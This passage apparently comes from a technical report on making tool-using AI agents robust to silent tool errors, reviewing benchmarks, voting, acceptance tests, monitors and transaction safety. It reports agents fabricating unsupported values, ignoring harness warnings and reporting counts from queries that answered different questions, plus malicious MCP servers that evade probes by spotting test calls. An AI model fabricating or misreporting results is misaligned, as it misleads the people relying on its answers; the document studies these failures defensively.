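Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research that runs small cloud applications and introduces faults into them. The agent must detect an incident, locate its source or diagnose its cause. To simulate a silent error, they made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty string. They compared RIVA with a ReAct agent, ran each task five times with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and allowed at most 45 steps. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

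| Condition | ReAct | RIVA, K = 1 | RIVA, K = 2 | RIVA, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools correct | 28.00 | 27.67 | 43.75 | 0 |
| Log tool returns nothing | 25.93 | 24.80 | 46.67 | 0 |
| Metrics tool returns nothing | 28.57 | 29.02 | 53.33 | 0 |

With K = 3, RIVA failed every task, even when all the tools worked. AIOpsLab doesn't offer three different ways to check the same property, so the tool-generation agent kept trying commands that failed, and 77 percent of the runs reached the step limit. The system lost liveness because it had too few alternatives. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest letting the agent continue with lower confidence when it can't find K ways to check a property. A designer can also count the available ways before choosing K.

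With K = 2, RIVA needed fewer steps than the ReAct agent. When all the tools were correct, 80 percent of its runs finished within 15 steps, compared with 60 percent for ReAct. No RIVA run took more than 17 steps, while a third of the ReAct runs reached 45. Token use peaked at 38,000 for RIVA and 78,000 for ReAct. With a faulty tool, RIVA still took at most 17 steps, and token use peaked at 50,000 for RIVA and 90,000 for ReAct. But in most of the runs with a faulty tool, RIVA used more tokens than ReAct. It used fewer only in the fifth of runs with the highest token use.

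### How much of RIVA's gain comes from tolerating faults?

Abuzakuk and colleagues report that RIVA raises the success rate with faulty tools from the ReAct agent's 27.3 percent to 50.0 percent, averaged over the two faults. But the faults barely lowered the ReAct agent's success rate, which averaged 28.0 percent with correct tools. Most of RIVA's advantage remained when every tool worked, so that part can't come from tolerating faulty tools.

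RIVA did better with a faulty tool than without one, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the empty replies removed a distraction. The ReAct agent's success on detection tasks also rose, from 50.0 to 62.5 percent, when the log tool returned nothing. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that the agent then turned to the metrics, which are shorter and easier to interpret.

The fault halved both agents' success rates on localisation tasks. Without logs, ReAct's rate fell from 22.2 to 11.1 percent and RIVA's from 40.0 to 20.0 percent. The researchers attribute RIVA's loss to its tool-generation agent, which did not record preliminary work, such as finding a service's correct name, and so had to repeat it.

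They attribute most of the improvement seen with correct tools to splitting the work between two agents, which keeps the verifier from losing track of its goal. But the K = 1 version has the same two agents and did no better than ReAct, which counts against this explanation. Getting a second result for each property seems to matter more, perhaps because it stops the verifier from deciding too early. A single agent that had to consult two tools would be a useful comparison.

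An empty string is also much easier to spot than a plausible wrong answer. If one tool returns nothing and another returns a page of logs, the verifier can use the logs. If the tools return two different numbers, the vote is tied and a language model has to judge which is right. The two tools may not be independent either, because if a log itself is wrong, fetching it through the management software and reading it on the machine return the same false entry. Results from one model and two tools that returned empty strings are therefore weak evidence of how well RIVA would handle ordinary silent errors.

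### ToxicBench

In September 2026, Tao and Yin tested agents on plausible but false tool results (*When Tools Silently Lie*). Their benchmark, ToxicBench, asks questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. The tool runs correctly, but a program alters its reply before the agent sees it, for example by attributing Store B's revenue of $450,000 to Store A. The table doesn't change, so the agent can find the error by reading the rows.

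Tao and Yin ran GPT-5.4 mini on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks. The table's last two columns cover only runs in which the agent received a false result.

| Framework | Tasks solved, correct results | Tasks solved, false results | Adopted the false answer without noticing or checking | Right after noticing or checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% | 33% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% | 15% |
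| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% | 32% |

Agents often didn't use the other route to the data. Across nine combinations of model and framework, they made a fresh check in 17 to 21 percent of runs when the tool returned a wrong total or swapped two labels. The rate was higher, at 44 to 67 percent, when the tool gave an outdated definition, confused two columns or returned misleading evidence.

Running the whole task again helped when the tool gave a false result only once. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one run solved 89 percent of the tasks. A second run that started from scratch solved all of them, because its tool calls returned correct data. When the second run was given the first answer to verify, it scored 90 percent. The real gap between the two kinds of second run is probably smaller, because the automatic scorer missed some correct answers. On 20 tasks that people marked, both kinds scored 100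 percent.

Repeated tool errors are harder for an agent to recover from. In a further 1,572 runs, later calls could also return false results. Tao and Yin found 101 cases in which the agent made a fresh check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had also returned false data. The number of checks therefore overstates how well an agent is protected, since it may be calling the same faulty tool again.

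A smaller experiment tested this with 24 questions about three public datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a false value and then a second reply to the same query. When the second reply was correct, the model answered correctly in 48 of 48 attempts if it started afresh and 47 of 48 if it reviewed its earlier work. When the second reply was also false, it answered correctly in 0 of 48 attempts under each condition. The model could still have checked the value by reading the raw rows or, for an average, by dividing the sum by the count, but it ran no successful query of this kind in those 96 attempts.

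### Why the harness should make the second call

The ToxicBench agents had to find a second route themselves, but agents also neglect checks that a designer provides. In *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on maths problems in which one tool result was false. Without a verifier, they got 72 and 81 percent right. In one test they could call a fresh copy of the model to review a result, and they did so in 7 of 54 runs. In another they could call a tool that checked the result by different mathematics, and they did so in 19 of 55. Accuracy in these tests was only 79 to 85 percent. When the harness always prompted them to reconsider before submitting, both models reached 100 percent.

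This doesn't show that reconsidering is enough in general. The 31 problems were easy to solve without tools, and the fault disappeared after one call, so the 11 runs that simply repeated the call received the correct value. Suggesting a check may do nothing. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), a prompt line asking the agent to check each result did not improve detection.

Agents also struggle to switch to another tool. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in which some tools had substitutes. The models coped best when each faulty tool had a simple replacement. When recovery required choosing among several sequences of tools, the extra complexity outweighed the benefit of having alternatives. Even when warned that tools might fail, agents recovered from lasting silent errors only about 18 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for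 lasting errors that the tool reported.

Extra calls alone help agents recover from tool faults less than a description of the fault does. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave five models another chance at the tasks they had failed from a set of 200 with recoverable tool faults. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short description of the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. A harness that compares two tools can supply part of that description by reporting which results conflict. The conflict may still be hard to resolve, since the best of 12 models succeeded on 46 percent of tasks with conflicting sources.

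### What redundancy costs

Calling three tools instead of one usually means paying three fees. It can also add many tokens if the model compares the results itself. Suppose each result is 2,000 tokens long and the agent takes ten more steps after receiving them. The two extra results then add 4,000 tokens to the model's context at each of those steps, or 40,000 in total. They add none if the harness compares the results and passes on only one. Some providers charge less for text the model has already processed, which would reduce the difference in price.

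Repeating a whole task takes more time and more tool calls than repeating a single call. In Tao and Yin's tests with false results, one run took 17 seconds on average and two runs took 36. Tool calls roughly doubled, from just over two to between four and five. Using a single tool doesn't avoid all of this overhead, because Yang and colleagues found that agents often make more calls when a tool returns false results.

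Extra suppliers add to the privacy and injection risks described earlier. Even a price query may reveal what a company plans to buy. These risks don't appear on the bill, so a designer can easily overlook them.

Cross-checking can also make an agent refuse to decide too often. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave small language models the reports of four programs that classify network traffic, and let the models pass cases to a human analyst. On 300 cases where the programs honestly disagreed, Llama 3.1 8B sent 63 percent to the analyst. A vote weighted by each program's past accuracy was right in at least 99 percent of the same cases. Zhang estimates that a model like this could send analysts about 2,400 easily settled cases a day.

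When Zhang corrupted one of the four programs, the models' accuracy fell to between 50 and 72 percent, mostly because they abstained. A plain majority vote did little better, at 71 to 72 percent. One of the programs was much weaker than the others, so a mistake by that program and a false report from the corrupted one could probably tie the vote.

Tao and Yin tried a rule under which the agent gave no answer whenever two runs disagreed. The agent no longer adopted false answers blindly, but when all the tools were correct, it solved only 13 of 20 numerical tasks and 6 of 10 others. With a rule that rechecked about half of the tasks, it solved 19 of the numerical tasks and all 10 of the others.

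### Calling a third tool only after a disagreement

The harness can avoid many of the extra calls that voting requires by calling a third tool only when the first two disagree. This sequential vote always gives the same result as calling all three, even if some of the tools return false answers.

Suppose each tool answers yes/no questions and is independently wrong with probability p. The first two disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The average number of calls is therefore

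2 + 2p(1 − p).

With p = 10 percent, this takes 2.18 calls on average instead of three, or 27 percent fewer, and the error rate is still 2.8 percent. With five tools, the harness can use the same method by starting with three, adding one at a time, and stopping when three agree. This takes 3.32 calls on average, and the error rate is 0.9 percent.

Sequential voting saves calls but can take longer. Suppose each tool replies in one second 95 percent of the time and in ten seconds otherwise, and slow replies are no more likely to be wrong. The table compares four designs.

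| Design | Average calls | Average wait | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 1 | 1.45 s | 10% |
| Three at once, wait for all | 3 | 2.28 s | 2.8% |
| Three at once, stop when two agree | 3 | 1.28 s | 2.8% |
| Two at once, then a third if they disagree | 2.18 | 2.14 s | 2.8% |

Waiting for all three tools is slow because any one of them can delay the answer. Stopping as soon as two of them agree is faster than using one tool, since one slow reply usually doesn't delay the answer. A designer can choose between making fewer calls and getting answers faster.

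The sequential design also discloses less data. If the harness always calls the tools in the same order, the third supplier sees only 18 percent of the queries. But the harness may not detect that the third tool has broken until it needs that tool, so an occasional test call is worthwhile.

When answers aren't limited to yes and no, three tools may give three different answers. If each wrong tool picks at random from ten false prices, as in the earlier camera example, all three answers differ about 2.5 percent of the time. The harness then needs a fallback, such as a fourth tool or a person. Otherwise it may keep searching for a match until it runs out of steps, as RIVA did.

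A low rate of third calls does not show that the tools are accurate. In the earlier example, where a shared database makes every tool wrong on 2 percent of questions, the sequential vote averages 2.15 calls, slightly fewer than with independent errors. But its error rate is 3.9 percent instead of 2.8, because the tools agree on the same wrong answer whenever the database causes the error.

Savings can also disappear when faults become common. If one of the first two tools starts giving consistently wrong answers, the harness needs a third call for almost every question. Zhang measured a similar effect in a system that called a language model only when four programs conflicted or a separate check contradicted their vote. It called the model in 0.7 percent of cases with no programs corrupted, 54 percent with one corrupted, and all cases with two or more corrupted. Each call took 3.4 seconds,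 so model time averaged about 0.02 seconds per case with no programs corrupted, 1.8 seconds with one, and 3.4 seconds with two. A simpler system that called the model every time took 2.3 seconds per call.

### When an extra tool is worth its price

Extra tools pay for themselves if the errors they prevent would cost more than the tools do. Let e₁ be the error rate without them, e₂ the error rate with them, L the loss from one wrong answer, and C the extra cost per question. They are worth using if

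(e₁ − e₂) × L > C.

With sequential voting and 10 percent errors, going from one tool to three lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points and takes 1.18 extra calls on average. The extra calls break even when a wrong answer costs 1.18/0.072, or about 16, times as much as a call. At two cents a call, that is 33 cents. The table gives the break-even loss for other cases, counting only the price of the calls.

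| Change | Errors avoided per 1,000 questions | Extra calls per question | Break-even loss, in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to three tools, 10% errors | 72 | 1.18 | 16 |
| Three to five tools, 10% errors | 19 | 1.14 | 59 |
| One to three tools, 1% errors | 10 | 1.02 | 105 |
| One to three tools, 10% errors, 2% shared | 61 | 1.15 | 19 |
| Three to five tools, 10% errors, 2% shared | 14 | 1.11 | 80 |

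Redundancy is worth less when the tools are already good, and each added pair of tools helps less than the one before. But for many tasks, a mistake doesn't have to be expensive for redundancy to pay off. If a call costs two cents and tools have a 1 percent error rate, going from one tool to three pays off once a mistake costs more than about $2.10. C should also include latency, disclosure and the risk of injection, which may matter far more than the fees when the data is sensitive.

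The error rates in the rule must come from ordinary use, but experiments usually inject faults on purpose. In Tao and Yin's test, the second run raised the success rate by 11 percentage points and added 19 seconds per task, so each extra success took just under three minutes of added waiting. But that test tried to introduce a false result into every task. If only one task in a hundred had such a fault, and the second run still added 19 seconds to every task, each extra success would take almost five hours. For deliberate attacks, the designer has to estimate how likely an attack is and how much damage it could do.

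A similar calculation shows when to refuse to answer and ask a person instead. Suppose two tools with independent 10 percent error rates disagree on a yes/no question. A third tool would settle the vote and be wrong 10 percent of the time, so its expected cost is the price of the call plus 0.1 × L, where L is the cost of a wrong answer. If a call costs two cents and asking a person who is always right costs $5, the third tool is the better choice when L is less than $49.80.

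## When does checking a result beat outvoting it?

Suppose an agent asks a tool for the prime factors of 8,051 and gets 83 and 97. Multiplying 83 by 97 is quicker than asking two more tools and taking a vote, and it gives better evidence. Engineers call such a check an acceptance test. It can replace voting when an answer is easier to check than to find.

### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell built a method of fault tolerance around acceptance tests in a 1975 paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, reprinted 1978). Its aim was to cope with leftover design mistakes in software as well as occasional hardware faults. The method, called a recovery block, works as follows:

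1. The system saves its current state and runs the main version of a program.
2. An acceptance test examines the result. If the result passes, the system uses it.
3. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternate version, whose result must pass the same test.
4. If no version passes, the system reports a failure.

For an agent, the alternate can be another tool, and restoring the state mostly means keeping the rejected result out of the model's context. Restoring the state is harder if the agent has already passed the result on. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper also described a "domino effect", in which one error can leave several interacting processes unable to recover. An agent should therefore test a result before sharing it with other agents.

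Recovery blocks also rest on assumptions, and Melliar-Smith (1983) lists four in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*: the specification is correct, the test recognises errors, the recovery mechanism works, and the alternates are independent of each other and of the test. He considers independence the main worry. For example, if a harness takes its list of valid filter names from the same mistaken documentation that the agent used, the wrong name will pass its test.

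When tools share a mistake, a voter accepts the false answer if most of them return it. A test that doesn't depend on the source of the mistake can reject that answer every time, which leaves the agent without an answer but doesn't mislead it.

To compare the two designs, let p be each tool's error rate and c the share of wrong answers that the test rejects. Suppose the test never rejects a correct answer, and the harness calls a second tool only when the first answer fails. If the tools' errors are independent, the harness accepts a wrong answer with probability

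p(1 − c)(1 + pc),

and gets no answer with probability (pc)². The table uses p = 10 percent. The "shared" columns use the earlier example in which one database makes every tool wrong on 2 percent of questions.

| Design | Average calls | Wrong, independent | Wrong, shared | No answer, independent | No answer, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, third tool only after a disagreement | 2.2 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
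| Test that catches 90% of errors | 1.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Test that catches 70% of errors | 1.1 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

If errors are independent, a test must catch about 74 percent of wrong answers to match the vote. At that rate, checking takes half as many calls as the vote, not counting the test runs themselves.

### Weak and strong checks

Many obvious checks catch far fewer errors than that. Each weak check below lets through a false answer that a stronger one would catch.

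| Task | Weak check | False answer that passes | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the samples that meet two conditions | The count is no larger than the count for one condition | 120 instead of 9, because the API ignored a filter | Also count the samples that fail the ignored condition |
| Find the prime factors of 1,001 | The factors multiply to 1,001 | 7 × 143 | Test whether each factor is prime |
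| Download a file | The file matches the hash that came with it | An altered file with a new hash | Get the hash from the publisher |
| List the orders from January | Every order has a January date | A list with half the orders missing | Compare the list's length with a separate count |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and a good hash function makes it impractical to create a different file with the same code. If a file's hash matches the publisher's, the file is the one the publisher released, but the data in it may still be wrong.

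Voting remains useful when an answer has no easy test. If a tool gives the price of a $400 camera as $350, the harness can confirm that the price is positive and in dollars, but only another source can show that it is false. An agent can easily confirm that a flight exists at the stated price, but showing that it is the cheapest flight means repeating the search.

### SilentGuard

To catch the silent errors that they had found in public research APIs, Dip and colleagues built a set of checks called SilentGuard, published in November 2026. It relies mainly on invariants, which are properties that must hold if an API works correctly. For a count with several conditions, it uses the identity

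N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A),

where N is the count that the API returns. In the catalogue example, 120 samples meet condition A, and 9 of those also meet B. A working API returns 9 for "A and B" and 111 for "A and not B", which add up to 120. If the API ignores the filter for B, it returns 120 for both, and 120 + 120 is not 120. The harness repeats this test for each condition, at a cost of two extra queries per condition.

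Other checks work when the identity is unavailable. The harness can reject a filter name that is missing from the API's published list. It can also change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. This value swap caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the survey. For lists, the harness checks that every record meets the conditions, that none appears twice, and that the length matches the reported total. Dip and colleagues examined 84 operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow at least one exact check besides the list of filter names.

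When a result fails an exact check, the harness repeats the call once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the number before the model can read it. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check. After rejecting two other answers, it reports that the count cannot be determined.

SilentGuard can also learn checks from past replies, such as checking that a field is positive because it always has been. A learned check may be wrong, so the harness estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of correct replies in which the pattern held. It withholds a result that fails the check only if this rate is at most 1 percent, which requires at least 98 correct replies. No learned check in the experiments had more than 52, so these checks only produced warnings.

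### Why a warning is not enough

Dip and colleagues tested seven open models on 36 counting tasks with a catalogue of 400 records. They introduced six types of fault, each recurring on every call. Unprotected agents reported a wrong count in 74.0 percent of runs with a fault. SilentGuard reduced this to 1.7 percent, and accuracy in runs without faults stayed at 84.9 percent.

A separate experiment shows which part of the method matters. A language model judged each count, with or without the results of the extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or a decision that the harness enforced. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

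| Information given to the judge | Verdict is advice | Harness enforces verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The results of the extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Enforcement was useless without evidence, because a wrong count looks like any other number. Evidence alone was almost as useless. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4 percent of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of the flagged runs. Agents also ignored a plain warning from the harness, based on an earlier version of the check, in 64.4 percent of cases.

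The agents had noticed the warnings, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40 percent of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Part of the problem was that they behaved as if they had to give a number. Adding a line that allowed "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning from 70.1 to 18.2 percent. Results varied widely by model, with some giving no wrong answers and one still answering wrongly 59 percent of the time. Without evidence, the same permission had almost no effect, much like the verification prompts that Yang and colleagues tried.

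Removing the failed count also matters. In a variant that left it visible but accepted only checked counts, 8.8 percent of answers were wrong. Agents often tried other queries until one passed, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna reported wrong counts in 59 to 89 percent of runs with a fault, and SilentGuard reduced this to between 0 and 1.4 percent. After a warning, Sol gave wrong answers in only 11 percent of these runs, but Terra and Luna still did in 54 and 63 percent. When the models had to run the checks themselves, they gave few wrong answers but solved only 20 percent of fault-free tasks, down from 92 percent. The designer therefore can't leave the final decision to the model, even when it has good evidence.

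### The price of withholding answers

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding answers. In runs with a fault, it returned "cannot be determined" 95.8 percent of the time and was correct 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.4 percent for an unprotected agent. The unprotected agent was sometimes right because some faults happened to leave the count unchanged. On these figures, SilentGuard is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

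Any system can reduce its wrong answers by refusing more often, so a fair test compares it with refusing equally often at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) applied this test to a different monitor, which stops an agent after two tool errors or when its answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini, wrong answers fell from 56 to 33 percent of tasks when the monitor was used, but it refused a third of the tasks. Refusing the same share at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37 percent.

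A stricter way of marking answers made the monitor look worse. Of 186 tasks that the monitor refused, the unmonitored agent had answered 100 wrongly, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 130 wrong answers. This was partly because the monitor flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures. It also couldn't detect a call with a valid but wrong argument, such as the wrong city, because the tool then returns a genuine result for that city.

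SilentGuard does much better by this standard. When a quarter of tasks have a fault, an unprotected agent answers 90 percent of them, and 24.6 percent of its answers are wrong. Random refusals would leave that share unchanged. SilentGuard answers 67 percent of tasks, and only 3.3 percent of its answers are wrong.

The agent can sometimes recover instead of refusing. On nine real APIs, Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation with one wrong filter name. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 percent and raised correct ones from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the simplest check, which compares filter names with the published list and did equally well alone. It shows the agent what to fix before the query runs. When the documentation instead gave the wrong date format for a valid filter, that check did not help. The value swap reduced wrong answers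 from 97 to 20 percent, but correct answers made up only 3 percent.

A harness that tries to repair a failed count by calculating it another way can produce another wrong count. Dip and colleagues' repair method found the correct count 57 percent of the time on the faults it was designed for. On six new types of fault, it produced 49 wrong counts in 216 tasks and marked them as verified, which is probably worse than leaving an error unmarked.

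SilentGuard makes no extra model calls of its own, but the agent takes more turns. An average run with a fault took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used 9,055 tokens instead of 3,183. The LLM judge took 47.2 seconds. Each filtered query also needed about five extra API queries. Stopping at the first failed condition reduces this to 2.3 for faulty results, but a correct result still has to pass every test.

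The main weakness of checking is that it can miss errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose a filter for "tumor" also matches "tumor-adjacent", so the catalogue returns 14 instead of 9. It then returns 106 instead of 111 for the opposite condition. The two counts still add up to the correct total of 120, so detecting the error requires an independent source. On the six new types of fault, which included some of this kind, SilentGuard only reduced wrong answers from 61.1 to 24.5 percent. When Dip and colleagues deliberately built an API to return consistent false counts, the full check caught 2.8 percent of them.

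### Checking the final answer

A harness can also check the agent's final answer against everything its tools returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (November 2026) tested such a monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. Their four agents ran on two Llama 3.1 models, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They worked on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and faced nine types of fault, such as timeouts, refused permissions and truncated results.

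The monitor examines the final answer in up to four ways:

- If the answer states no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
- If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows that the tools returned.
- For other values, code looks for them in the tools' outputs and objects if none of the main ones appears there.
- A language model checks only whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

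The researchers gave the language model this narrow job because an earlier version, which asked it whether an answer was invented, worked badly. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones. In the new version, an objection sends the agent back to revise its answer once, so the agent can still give a correct answer after a mistaken objection. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, advises the agent during the task after a visible error.

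Across 2,100 runs with faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. It reduced fabrication, meaning final answers with wrong or unsupported values, from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. Without the language model's check of the final answer, 54.7 percent of answers were correct and 13.4 percent were fabricated.

Advice may have worked better here than in the SilentGuard experiments because every task had another route to the answer, so an agent that took the advice could still succeed. The adviser was also a stronger model than any of the agents, and Kaynar and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from its help. The adviser made an average of 6.4 calls per run, which takes far more compute than running a few lines of code.

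The monitor helped least with truncated results, reducing fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The sum was correct for the rows it had, so recalculating it did not reveal the error. The monitor's adviser also responds only to visible errors, and a truncated result produces none. A separate count of the rows could have revealed the missing half if that count was correct.

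### Learning which tools to trust

When the harness can't check a single result, as with the camera's price, it can test the tool instead. It sends queries whose answers the designer already knows, such as prices someone has checked by hand. As with the all-wrong rate, 300 test queries without an error put the tool's error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only if the test queries resemble real ones. A tool that answers from an old database may pass every test on prices that haven't changed for a year and still do badly on this week's prices.

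Tools also change, so the harness should keep probing. Suppose a share q of all queries are probes, and the tool can't distinguish them from real ones. Each false answer then has a probability q of landing on a probe, so the average number of false answers that reach the agent before the harness catches one is

(1 − q)/q.

If 5 percent of queries are probes, an average of 19 errors go undetected before a probe catches one, whether the tool is wrong often or rarely. Probing is therefore good at finding a tool that has become unreliable, but it offers little protection against a single important error.

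Zhou and colleagues' MCPShield defends against malicious MCP servers by adjusting trust at three stages. Before using a server, it generates harmless test calls from the tools' descriptions, and a language model judges whether the replies match those descriptions. MCPShield rejects the server if too many replies don't match. While a tool runs, a sandbox limits which files and network addresses it can reach and records what it does. Later, MCPShield periodically compares the tool's recent behaviour with its behaviour in the first few uses.

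Across 76 malicious servers and six models, MCPShield raised the average defence rate from 10 to 95 percent. It also rejected some harmless servers, from 2 percent with GPT-4o-mini to 29 percent with Qwen3-235B. The attacks mostly involved harmful actions, such as stealing data or damaging files, which a sandbox can record. A remote service that returns a false price does nothing unusual on the agent's computer, so the 95 percent rate is weak evidence of how well MCPShield catches silent errors. Its test calls also have no known correct answers to compare results with, and a plausible false price would fit the tool's description.

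### Tools that behave well until it matters

A malicious tool can earn trust by giving correct answers while little is at stake. It can quote a thousand small orders correctly at no loss, then give a false price for one order of $100,000. With probes on 5 percent of queries, that false answer has a 95 percent chance of avoiding them. The chance is higher if the tool can recognise probes, perhaps because they are always small or repeat the same products. MCPShield marks its test calls as mock requests, so a hostile server could easily recognise them and behave well whenever it receives one.

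Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this strategy, known as a rug pull, in which a server behaves well at first and turns harmful later. The test calls alone stopped between 2 and 55 percent of these attacks, depending on the model. Adding the sandbox and the later comparisons raised the average defence rate to between 79 and 98 percent. These later stages work because harmful behaviour leaves traces on the machine, but they may come too late if the attacker needs only one harmful act.

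An honest tool can also turn harmful after a change of owner or a software update. The harness can make a deliberate attack harder to time by withholding clues about the stakes. For example, a request for the price of one camera doesn't need to mention that the company plans to buy 250. The harness should still get the price from a second supplier before placing the large order, however reliable the first has been.

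## Can redundancy protect actions such as payments and deletions?

An agent can ask three tools for a price without changing the price, and the harness can discard the extra replies. But if it asks three payment services to send a supplier $400, they send $1,200 in total. Voting on the replies can't prevent this, because each service moves the money before the harness has any replies to compare. Trying the services one at a time isn't safe either, because if the first pays but reports a failure, the harness calls the second and pays the bill twice.

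Some actions are idempotent, which means that doing them several times has the same effect as doing them once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) explains that in HTTP, the protocol that most web services use, requests to read, replace or delete something are idempotent. POST requests, which often create something new, such as a payment, are not idempotent.

Deleting file 17 three times leaves the same files as deleting it once, but extra tools make a mistaken deletion more likely. As with injected instructions, one faulty tool is enough to do the harm, and the others can't outvote it. The wording of a command also matters, because "delete the oldest backup" removes another backup each time a tool repeats it.

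### State machine replication

It is possible to copy a service that performs actions, but only under strict conditions. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, describes the standard method. A state machine, in this sense, is a program that stores data and carries out commands that read or change it. Its outputs depend only on the sequence of requests it has processed, and not on the time or on other activity in the system. The method has three requirements:

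- All the copies start with the same data and follow the same deterministic rules.
- Every working copy receives every request and processes the requests in the same order.
- A voter accepts the output that most of the copies return.

With 2f + 1 copies, the majority output is correct even if f copies are Byzantine. Agreeing on the order of requests can require more copies. Castro and Liskov's protocol, for example, uses 3f + 1.

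Suppose a company keeps its own ledger on three computers, each showing a balance of $1,000. An agent records a payment of $400, and each computer subtracts $400 from its copy. The company has still recorded only one payment, because the three balances represent one account. If a faulty computer then reports $200, the other two outvote it with $600. The computers must process payments in the same order because, if the account can't cover two payments, each computer accepts whichever it processes first, and they could otherwise accept different ones.

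External payment services don't meet these conditions. A company's accounts with three providers hold separate money, so they are not copies of one account. Each provider also serves other customers, whose requests the agent can't put into a common order. Providers' fraud checks may give different results, so two honest services can respond differently to the same request. Email fails the voting requirement most clearly, since a recipient gets all three messages when the agent sends one through each of three services.

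Schneider points out that if a single device carries out a system's output, the system can't tolerate that device's failure. His remedy is to copy the device as well and let whatever receives the outputs combine them. For example, several actuators can drive one flap on an aircraft's wing, which then moves in the direction most of them push. This remedy doesn't work for payments, because they add up instead of cancelling out.

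A service can, however, count requests before it acts. If three copies of an agent each send it the same payment request, the service can wait until two requests match and then pay once. Schneider describes this arrangement for clients that may be faulty. Either the service or a gate in front of it has to do the counting.

### When the reply misreports the action

Even if the harness sends a payment only once, it still has to find out whether the payment went through. A tool may report a failure after succeeding, which invites a second payment, or report success after doing nothing, which leaves the bill unpaid. Mansoor and colleagues study four ways in which a tool's reply and its effect can come apart:

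- **Timeout after dispatch:** the service may have acted, but its reply doesn't arrive in time.
- **Delayed visibility:** the action succeeds, but a read soon afterwards returns the old data.
- **Partial success:** only part of the action takes effect, and the reply may still report success.
- **Stale conflict:** the action fails because someone else has changed the data since the agent last read it.

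Their remedy is a wrapper around each tool call that checks the state before retrying. For each action, the designer writes a postcondition, which tests whether the action had its full effect. For an invoice, the test is that a row exists with the right invoice number and amount. Checking only that a row exists would miss a partial success. After an ambiguous reply, such as a timeout, the wrapper waits and then applies the test. It reports success if the action has taken effect and repeats the action if it hasn't. If the result is unclear, it waits and tries again, up to a limit.

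The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The comparison agent retried without checking. Each figure below comes from 25 runs.

| Task and fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, wrapper |
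|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Success rates alone can hide duplicated actions. On the invoice task, with blind retries at the high fault level, the agent nearly always reached the right final state but duplicated an action in three-quarters of the runs. The wrapper's perfect score on the customer task may not rule out duplicates either, because the published postcondition checks the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages.

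In a separate comparison on the customer task, blind retries succeeded about 58 percent of the time, checking and then retrying if necessary about 72 percent, and checking without retrying about 80 percent. The gap between the last two may be due to chance, but it fits the researchers' explanation that each retry can introduce another fault or duplicate.

The wrapper is designed for ambiguous replies, so it doesn't protect against clear but false ones. It accepts a report of success or definite failure without checking it. If a report of failure is false, the agent might pay a second time through another service. The published algorithm can also produce a false report itself, because it returns "failure" after its last permitted retry without checking whether that retry worked. A design for Byzantine tools has to check the state after every important action, whatever the tool replies.

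### Idempotency keys

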